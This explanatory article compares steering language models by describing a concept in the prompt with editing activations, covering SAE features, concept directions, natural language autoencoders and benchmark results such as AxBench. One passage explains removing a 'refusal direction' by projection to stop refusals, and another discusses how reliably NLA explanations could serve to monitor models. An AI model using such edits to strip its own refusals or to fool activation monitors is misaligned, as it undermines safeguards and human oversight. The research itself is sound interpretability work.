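# Acting on interpretability findings: describing a concept in the prompt versus editing activations

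## What are the two ways to act on an interpretability finding?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, a typical finding links a concept to a pattern in the model's internal numbers. The concept may be concrete, like the Eiffel Tower, or abstract, like sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. There are two ways to use such a finding to change the model's behaviour. One is to describe the concept in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The other is to leave the prompt unchanged and edit the internal numbers while the model runs.

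Both methods leave the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) unchanged, so either is easy to undo. An instruction in the prompt depends on how the model interprets language, while editing activations bypasses that interpretation and forces a change even if no text would have produced it.

### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Every token enters the model as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

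In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for each layer, which in words is

new vector = old vector + output of attention + output of the MLP

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed. This makes it the usual place for an edit: whatever a researcher adds there travels on to the later layers in the same channel as the model's own contributions.

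Individual numbers in an activation rarely correspond to single concepts. The architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream no special role, and even in parts of the network where the coordinates do matter, one unit often fires for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for concept directions, which are directions in activation space whose presence is associated with a concept. If v is a concept direction of length one, the dot product h·v measures how much of the concept an activation h contains. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Some concepts seem to lie on curved surfaces instead. And in their example, a direction that controls refusal may not be the only place where a model represents refusal.

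### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method contrasts two sets of texts. A researcher runs the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that do not, averages the activations in each set, and subtracts:

v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of controlling language models, used 72 responses with each concept and 72 without it, and scaled the resulting difference to length one.

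The formula doesn't specify which activations to average, and the choice greatly affects how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the source texts and token positions, keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. For example, a direction for emoji-heavy writing can come from activations in an answer full of emoji, or from a request for such an answer, at the last token before the answer begins. Across three models and four kinds of task, directions from the end of the request worked in 48 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for directions averaged over answers alone. Averaging over the request and answer together worked in 43 percent, so the answer-only directions did worse because they left out the request. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations for steering a behaviour come from the state in which the model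 is about to produce it. Activations that only record the behaviour may make it easy to detect but still work poorly for steering.

A second method trains a probe, a small classifier that estimates from h·w whether a token comes from a text with the concept. Training adjusts the vector w, which then serves as the direction. In AxBench, probes detected concepts as well as differences of means did, but when Wu and colleagues added the probes' directions to activations, the steering score was less than half that of differences of means. This is probably because a probe can use any property that separates its two sets of texts, including properties the model doesn't use when it writes.

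Both methods start from a concept that somebody has already named. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the compact notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do this kind of research, an encoder turns h into a list of values z, mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

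ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here each subscripted z is the value of one feature on the current token, d is that feature's fixed decoder direction, and b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to 35 percent of the variance in that layer may therefore lie outside the dictionary, where searching the features cannot find it.

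SAE features are identified only by index numbers. A feature label is a short description of what a feature responds to, usually written by a language model. The labelling model summarises what the passages with the highest values for that feature have in common. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen models, distinguishes two ways of picking a feature to steer with. One compares average feature values between texts with and without the concept. The other searches the labels, which is quick, but every later step then depends on the label being accurate.

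Those words tend to describe what activates a feature most strongly. At its highest activations, the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude responds almost only to mentions of that bridge. At lower activations, it also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions, none of which its name suggests. Wu and colleagues add that the automatic labels in the public catalogue they used are biased towards particular words and miss more abstract patterns. How much this matters in practice is disputed. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) report in *Steering LLMs?* that SAE steering improves a great deal on the same benchmark with a different procedure for selecting and labelling features.

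### The three edits

An activation edit is any direct change to activations while the model runs. The most common one is addition:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is then a steering vector, and the number α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

Two-dimensional vectors are enough to show what happens. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The activation's component along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. With α = 5, addition gives

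h′ = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5)

and the component along v rises from 2 to 7. The part of h at right angles to v stays exactly as it was.

Removal takes the existing component out by projection:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

In the example, this is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both formulas, adding a refusal direction to make a model refuse and projecting it out to stop refusals. Addition shifts every token's activation by the same amount, while removal has no strength to choose and changes each activation only as far as it already contains the direction.

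A third edit fixes the component at a set value c:

h′ = h + (c − h·v)v

With c = 0 this is removal. With c = 3 the example becomes (2.6, 1.8). For an SAE feature the usual name is clamping, and the procedure looks more elaborate. The researcher encodes the activation, overwrites the feature's value with c, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. In the formula that Wu and colleagues give, most of these terms cancel, and what remains is

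h′ = h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's current value and d its decoder direction. Clamping is thus addition with a strength that adjusts itself from token to token, and the SAE's reconstruction errors do not leak into the edited activation. Whether it beats plain addition is unsettled. It did worse on average in AxBench, which used Google's Gemma models, and better for the Eiffel Tower feature described next.

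### The Eiffel Tower by both routes

The best-known activation edit is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a public demonstration in which the company turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet until the model's answers began to revolve around the bridge. An imitation with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer model with freely available weights, is easier to follow because anyone can inspect the parts. An SAE for layer 15 contains a feature, number 21576, and the passages that activate it most strongly all refer to the Eiffel Tower. Its highest value in the SAE's training data is 4.77. Describing the concept in the prompt and editing activations both start from this finding.

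The prompt route starts with verbalization, which means putting an internal finding into natural language. Here the resulting label might be "references to the Eiffel Tower". The next step turns this label into a steering prompt, an instruction to show or avoid the concept. Wu and colleagues automate this step by giving the concept to a second language model, which writes a prompt instructing the first to include the concept in its responses even where it seems out of place, with examples if they help. They then put this prompt before the user's request. For the tower, it might read "Mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, whatever the question." The model processes the instruction like any other text, computing activations for its tokens, and attention carries information from them to the tokens of the answer. This method does not edit feature 21576 directly. The feature may become more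 active while the model writes about the tower, and it may or may not be the reason the model does so.

Once researchers have picked a feature, they can edit the activations without describing the concept in words. They look up the feature's decoder direction, scale it to length one and multiply it by a chosen strength. While the model runs, a few lines of code add the resulting vector to the residual stream at layer 15, and later layers use the altered activations. The user's question can be about anything, and nothing in the text mentions Paris.

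Choosing the strength takes trial and error. An α of 4.77 is a natural unit because it adds about as much of the direction as the strongest passage in the data contained. Wu and colleagues express strengths as multiples of such a maximum. They tried 14 multiples for every concept, had a language model score the answers, chose the best multiple on half of the test questions and measured its performance on the other half. In the Eiffel Tower model, only a narrow range of strengths has a visible effect without producing repetitive nonsense. The researcher also has to decide which tokens to edit. Ye and colleagues, for example, add their vectors only while the model generates its answer, not while it processes the question.

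### Access and lost information

Anyone who can send text to a model can use a steering prompt, but editing activations requires running the model on hardware where you can read and overwrite them. In practice, that means using an open model or working at the company that owns a closed one. People outside Anthropic could tell Claude 3 Sonnet to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, but they could not clamp the corresponding feature. The original finding always requires access to the model's internals, but once someone with that access has described it in words, people without access can act on it through a prompt.

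A description in a prompt can also be reused easily in other models. A steering vector is specific to one layer of one model, and its numbers mean nothing in another model, which may not even use vectors of the same length. Wu and colleagues partly solved this by learning a mapping between directions in a smaller and a larger Gemma model. The transferred directions kept about 86 percent of the steering score of native ones, but learning the mapping required thousands of matched directions from both models, and therefore access to the internals of both.

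Both methods lose information. With a prompt, the label first reduces a feature's whole range of responses to a phrase. The prompt is also less precise about strength, because a feature has a value on every token, while an instruction has only words such as "always" or "slightly", which the model has to interpret. Turning the label into a prompt can also add content that was never in the finding. Feature 21576 got its label because it is high on passages about the tower, but the instruction requires the tower to appear in answers about tax law. Finally, the model has to interpret the prompt as a whole and weigh it against everything else in the conversation.

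The vector omits the context in which the feature normally activates. When Llama processes a real passage about the Eiffel Tower, other features rise along with feature 21576, perhaps for Paris, ironwork or tourism, and the model has further Eiffel Tower features at other layers. The edit raises one direction by a preset rule and leaves the other features at that layer at the values produced by the unrelated question. If the SAE split the concept across several features, or left part of it in the unexplained variance, the vector carries only part of the concept.

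### What "faithful" can mean

People comparing the two routes often ask which is more faithful to the finding. "Faithful" can refer to at least three properties, and an intervention can have one without the others.

An intervention can be faithful in the sense that its description matches the finding. A feature's label matches if it fits the passages where the feature is active, at low values as well as high ones, and if raising the feature has the effect one would expect from the label. This matters most for the prompt route, because the model receives only the description. Natural language autoencoders are one attempt to measure the match. Each is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from the text.

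An intervention is faithful to the mechanism if it changes behaviour through the internal component that the finding identified. A model told to mention the Eiffel Tower could comply through its general ability to follow instructions, with feature 21576 active only as a by-product. Editing activations acts directly on the chosen direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector may affect several features at once or produce the desired behaviour through an unintended pathway. Successful steering is evidence that a direction has causal influence, but it does not establish that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

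An intervention can also be faithful to the model's own range of states, meaning that it produces an internal state the model could reach from some text alone. A prompt always does this because the model is responding to an input as usual, but an edit may not. In the two-dimensional example, addition stretched an activation from length 2.2 to length 7.1, and there may be no text that produces a vector like that at that layer. Removal carries the same risk, because zero is not necessarily a normal value for the component. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point about projection, which erases the linearly readable information about a concept but does not guarantee that the resulting activation is meaningful to the model. Removing the refusal direction caused one of the paper's models, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, to produce nonsense.

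An intervention is robust if its effect persists despite changes that shouldn't matter, such as a rephrased question, a longer conversation or a competing instruction. It is auditable if someone other than its author can determine what it changed and check how it affects the model's behaviour.

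## Does a written description capture what was found in the activations?

A steering prompt can be no more accurate than the description it is based on. Researchers can check a description by testing whether it predicts when the internal pattern is active, whether changing the pattern has the effect expected from the description, or whether using the description as a prompt reproduces the behaviour. A description can pass one of these checks and fail another.

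### Feature labels describe when, not what for

A labelling model summarises the passages that most activate a feature, and researchers score the label by how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text. OpenAI researchers first automated this procedure for single neurons in GPT-2, and others later applied it to SAE features. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label can score highly whether it describes what the feature does or something that merely occurs alongside it.

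This is because the layers before a feature determine when it is active, while the layers after it determine its effect. Passages and activation values are evidence only about the earlier layers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) cites several studies that measured the gap between a feature's inputs and its effects. Huang and colleagues found little causal effect behind even high-confidence explanations of neurons, and Arad and colleagues found that features that score well on their inputs rarely score well on their outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed basing the description on the feature's effect on the model's output instead.

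Researchers often check a feature's label by steering, but usually with one feature at one typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried many strengths. They also compared a single feature with several features together, and with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the feature's direction at strength 1,000, where the average prompt activation had length 1,577, reduced this to zero. At strength 500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimers, but only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with a similar feature at strength −200 also stopped the disclaimers, and the model spoke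 as a collective "we" in text that passed every coherence check.

Someone writing a prompt from the Qwen label would ask for more disclaimers, but turning the feature up far enough removes them. The label is a fair summary of the passages but a poor guide to what the direction does at different strengths.

Labels written for one feature at a time can also miss what features do together. Suppressing any one of three nearly perpendicular Qwen features left recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact. Suppressing all three turned some of them into text that kept its grammar but had placeholders in place of content. A strict detector flagged 7 of 72 answers with all three suppressed, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matched size, so the size of the edit alone does not explain the damage.

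It is unclear how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further case in which steering produced a different but coherent style. At the strengths that changed the style, the text had already begun to degenerate. The usual detectors, which look for loops and abnormal length, missed this even where word variety had dropped to a third of normal. Some earlier steering checks may therefore have confirmed labels from degenerated text.

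### How a natural language autoencoder works

A feature's label applies wherever the feature occurs, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes one activation, for one token in one context. NLAs don't need a dictionary of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and trained NLAs for three Claude models.

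Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. One special token in this prompt stands for the vector, and the researchers replace that token's embedding (the vector the model takes as input for the token) with the activation h, rescaled to a suitable length. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor is cut off at the layer h came from. It receives only z from the verbalizer and reads it inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a reconstruction ĥ.

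Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length one beforehand. They report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the error of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and their mean, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and guessing the mean every time gives 0.

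The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the true activations from the explanations. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of sampled words, and the error cannot be backpropagated through them. It generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

The loss does not require z to be true, or even readable. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never been trained on a mid-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the features a language model would probably use to predict the next words. Both halves train on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations, which gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between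 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. The style of the explanations, and perhaps some of their content, thus comes from one model's guesses about the features another model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

They also checked whether the two halves had developed a private code for communicating with each other. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. When they edited an explanation and turned the edit into a steering vector, the model's behaviour sometimes changed to match the edit.

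### Invented details

NLA explanations contain many false statements about the model's input text. For a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, explanations referred to an introductory line that did not exist. For a passage about Korean historical records, an explanation named a specific chronicle that was not in the passage.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the source text. Claims about themes, such as that a passage concerns the records of a Korean dynasty, were correct more often than claims about named people or quotations. Most false claims were still related to the subject. A claim that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, even as the reconstructions improved.

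Anyone writing a steering prompt from an NLA explanation should therefore keep the recurring theme and drop the details. This advice is based on claims about the input text. Nobody knows whether themes are also more reliable than details in claims about what the model intends or believes, because those can't be checked against the text.

Rewarding accuracy directly helps, but it can also make explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and added 50 final training steps in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially and results on their other tests changed little, except that the NLAs became worse at naming concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the explanations made fewer false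 claims mainly by becoming vague. One described an announcement about a Korean language programme as an "academic event" with some "language or cultural participation", which is too vague to turn into an instruction.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Critics argue that the invented details are a consequence of the training goal. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text that distinguishes it from other activations, even if the text is wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld imagine an explanation in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model deciding to soften bad news. If the list of words is enough to locate the activation, the reconstructor would do just as well if the part about bad news were replaced with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class.

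Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor responds to truth, since deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld suggest that it may instead respond to how closely a claim relates to the subject, because deleting false but related claims also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Deleting true claims would then do the most damage because they tend to be the most closely related.

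Denamganaï tested this question in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026), using a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Another model changed one claim in the NLA's explanation of an activation from a real conversation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the version whose activation was closer to the real one was selected. This test favours the NLA, because a human reader can't compare a text with the activation itself.

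The original explanation beat explanations of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat versions containing one false claim 60.2 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This second result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 percent, so it is compatible with chance.

Changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction of the unedited explanation already missed the true activation by 22 degrees. The movement was also nearly at right angles to the existing error, so it hardly changed the distance to the true activation. A false claim increased the error by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

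The weakest point of the experiment is that Denamganaï treats the NLA's original explanation as true. Such explanations contain many false claims, so some edits may have replaced one false claim with another, which would push the result towards chance. The experiment also covers only one released NLA, and it tests claims about the conversation but not about the model's plans.

Another experiment, by Zhang and Turner and summarised by Denamganaï, doesn't depend on that assumption. They trained two NLAs that differed only in their warm-start texts, which were plausible for one and deliberately implausible for the other. The NLA trained on implausible texts reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the other, but a judge model rated only 0.7 percent of its claims as plausible, against 7.6 percent for the other. The rate for the NLA trained on plausible texts had itself fallen from 21 percent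 during reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic reported a flat rate for its Claude NLAs, though the models and the judging differed. Two NLAs can thus reconstruct activations almost equally well while one makes far fewer plausible claims, so a high FVE is not a reason to trust the wording of an explanation.

### What the input text already gives away

A description can be accurate but reveal nothing about the model's internals if it only repeats the model's input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this problem in two methods older than NLAs. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model without this training. A typical question is what currency is used in a country that appears in the input.

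The baseline was the same language model given the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, the same as LIT and well above the 38 percent of Patchscopes. With a Ministral model, the baseline scored 68 percent and LIT scored 61 percent. Answering these questions correctly is therefore not evidence that a verbalizer has read anything from the activations that wasn't already in the text.

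In the same study, the researchers taught a target model facts about invented people and tested whether a verbalizer that had not learned those facts could read them from the target's activations. When the facts fitted the associations of a person's name, LIT gave the right country 72 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 3 percent when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, and to zero when the names and attributes were wholly invented. The researchers then reversed the roles, so that only the verbalizer had learned the invented facts. It named the right favourite food in 45 percent of cases, and these answers came from its own training, because the target model had never learned them.

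An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of its target and shares most of the target's knowledge. This makes this kind of error less likely to cause a wrong answer, but harder to notice.

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence on the other side. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. The model saw either the document or NLA explanations of a few activations from its own reading of that document. Across 32 phrasings of the request, it was nearly always more accurate with the explanations. The activations apparently held information that the model did not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the information was in the document, and the NLA made it available to a weaker model.

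Writing a steering prompt requires knowing what drives a model's behaviour, not just what the model has detected about an author. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's answer. Several methods based on activations, including NLAs, did no better than reading the transcript. Longer training does not reliably help either. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, the NLAs got better at mentioning a plausible method behind a mathematical answer over the first 100 steps and then got worse, while reconstruction kept improving.

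### Putting the description back into a prompt

The most direct test of the prompt route is to use a description as a prompt and measure its effect. This works best with a vector whose effect is known beforehand. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, created such vectors by adding new words to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and training only their embeddings. Each word had 2,100 training examples, in which a question ended with a request for an answer of the new kind and was followed by a response with the intended property, such as being a single sentence. These vectors enter at the model's input, so they aren't findings about a hidden layer, but describing them in words poses the same problem.

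The researchers then asked the model what the new word meant. They collected answers to a twelve-question questionnaire and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condense them into one longer description. They also asked for synonyms. In what they call plug-in evaluation, the description or synonym takes the place of the new word in the prompt, and the score is the share of the behavioural gap that it closes:

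share = (result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

| Trained property | Learned word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
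| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions kept most of the effect. Those for flattery and brevity kept all of it, while the one for frequent use of "like" lost about two thirds. Single words did much worse. The 39 percent is for the best synonym, chosen after testing, and the first synonym on the list closed only 25 percent of the gap. Several synonyms also seem to reflect the ordinary word the embedding started from more than the behaviour it learned. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and the model's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

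A description can pass this test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, more than the learned word itself, but it was an instruction to produce a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters, whereas the training examples were deliberately incorrect answers. Gibberish also counts as wrong, so the description scored high even though it had changed the concept.

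A word can also work as a prompt without telling a human reader what it is for. One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack", which doesn't suggest a one-sentence answer to a person. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65 percent of the way to a single sentence. The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

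Much more was lost when the vectors encoded whole tasks. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors that researchers place before the input and tune until the model performs a task well. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts of 20 vectors each for Llama 3.1 8B, then trained a second copy of the model to translate them into text. Used as ordinary prompts, the translations kept an average of 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance.

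The missing 68 percent combines several kinds of loss, so it does not measure how much of a soft prompt is impossible to put into words. The translator was trained on the written instructions for each task, which may not match what the soft prompt had encoded. The translator also makes mistakes, and Llama may fail to carry out even a correct instruction.

For example, one soft prompt sorted sentences about five types of medicine. The translator correctly named antivirals, antibiotics, analgesics and antifungals, but it left out antipyretics, which reduce fever, and added antiseptics, which were not among the categories.

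## Which route changes behaviour more, and at what cost in quality?

In most published comparisons, a steering prompt gets a concept into a model's answers more reliably than an activation edit, and the answers stay more fluent and relevant. The size of the gap depends mainly on how the edited direction was obtained. Directions chosen by label from a public SAE catalogue do badly, carefully selected features do much better, and vectors trained specifically for steering have outperformed prompting on some models.

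### How AxBench scores an answer

Most later work on this question builds on AxBench. To build it, Wu and colleagues sampled feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. They drew 500 labels for each of four subsets, which cover layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Some labels name a topic, such as rental services, and others a kind of text, such as C++ syntax.

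Each method starts from the label. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the steering prompt. For the label "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", it produced a prompt with examples about the weather and work. The SAE method adds the direction of the feature the label came from. The difference-of-means method uses responses GPT-4o-mini wrote to express the label.

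For each concept, Gemma then answers ten everyday instructions in at most 128 tokens each. GPT-4o-mini, now acting as judge, separately rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, how closely its topic relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. A single combined rating didn't work, because the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. Without the fluency rating, a model could score well with fragments of text that merely touch on the concept and the instruction.

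The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Wu and colleagues show two explanations of natural selection by Gemma-2-9B, both steered towards positive sentiments. The prompted answer explained the process correctly in a warm tone and compared nature to a sculptor. The judge gave it 1 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. The answer produced with the SAE feature at four times its maximum activation called natural selection "a resounding success" and praised the enthusiasm of everyone who took part, as if it had been a public event. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, so the score is 3 / (1 + 1 + 1/2) = 1.2.

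These are the average scores at layer 20:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced alongside the benchmark, trains a direction both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely.

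A single answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so an average of 0.191 means that at most 19 percent of the answers steered with SAE features received no zero ratings. By the same reasoning, more than half of the answers from prompting the larger model received none. Using the larger model also raised the score for prompting more than for any of the three edits in the table.

Tuning gave the edits an advantage, because Wu and colleagues selected the best edit strength for each concept but used each steering prompt as GPT-4o-mini first wrote it.

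### The prompt and the judge share a label

The model that writes the steering prompt and the model that judges the answer receive the same label. A prompted answer is therefore rated on how well its concept matches a description that Gemma had just read. The procedure doesn't check whether the SAE feature behind the label became active, so prompting could score just as well on invented labels that belong to no feature. A high score shows that the answer fits the description, but not whether the prompt engaged the mechanism that the finding identified.

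A wrong label lowers the score of the edit but not of the prompt. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that sometimes encoded beans or coffee beans instead. Raising it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. A prompt written from the same label would ask for coffee. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the weak SAE results.

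Bad labels can't explain the whole gap, though. The difference of means is computed from texts written to fit the label, not from the SAE feature, yet it scored only 0.322 on Gemma-2-9B, less than a third of the score for prompting.

The judge also makes mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma with a feature they had matched to the topic "training", and it filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", a term for muscle growth. The judge gave this a concept rating of 0. It gave the same rating to an answer steered towards Spain in which Gemma had written Spanish inside a code example. Errors like these probably lower the scores of edits more than those of prompts, because a prompted model has read the label and is likely to use its words. Jørgensen and Hansen also had a group of Danish students rate some answers. The students were more generous than the judge on some ratings,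 but the trial was small and showed no clear bias for or against either method.

A task with correct answers can be scored without a judge. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two objects was more similar to a third. The 46 objects were roughly round fruits, vegetables and manufactured items of known typical diameter. In the prompt condition, the question said whether to judge by size or by kind. In the edit conditions, the question was neutral, and the criterion was supplied only by adding a difference of means, an SAE feature or a similar vector to the activations. Prompting produced more correct answers than editing for both size and kind in all three models.

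Studdiford and colleagues then used each model's 2,500 judgments to map the objects, placing those the model treated as similar close together, and compared this map with one drawn from people's judgments. For kind, the prompted models' maps correlated with the human map at 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.26 to 0.66 for models edited using differences of means. However, the unsteered models reached 0.71 to 0.79 with the neutral question, since they tend to judge by kind anyway. Much of prompting's advantage here therefore came from preserving the model's default organisation, while editing moved the models further from the human map.

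Judging by size required a real change in the models' behaviour. Prompted models still gave more correct answers than edited models, but their maps, which show the overall pattern of judgments, were not reliably closer to the human map.

### Choosing a better feature

AxBench tested labels sampled from a catalogue, without first checking whether the features behind them could steer the model. Arad and colleagues instead selected SAE features for their effect on the model's output, and scored 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, as quoted in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026). That is almost three times the original 0.191 and well above the difference of means, but still about half the score for prompting.

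Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For every SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They scored each pair of a feature and a tag by the share of predicted posts that had the tag and the share of tagged posts that were correctly predicted. They discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

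They steered Gemma-2-9B by clamping these features, choosing a separate strength for each. On several forums, steering scored close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices and scored about 0.6 in AxBench. Prompting still did better, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a typical catalogue label.

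The gap between features and prompts almost disappeared on the concept rating alone, so most of the remaining gap in overall score came from relevance and fluency. For example, when Jørgensen and Hansen raised a feature for China and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, Gemma recommended the sights of Beijing. The judge gave this answer the full 2 points for concept but 0 for relevance, so it scored zero overall. Other answers were relevant and still included the concept. With a feature for alcohol raised, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly, which scored 1.5.

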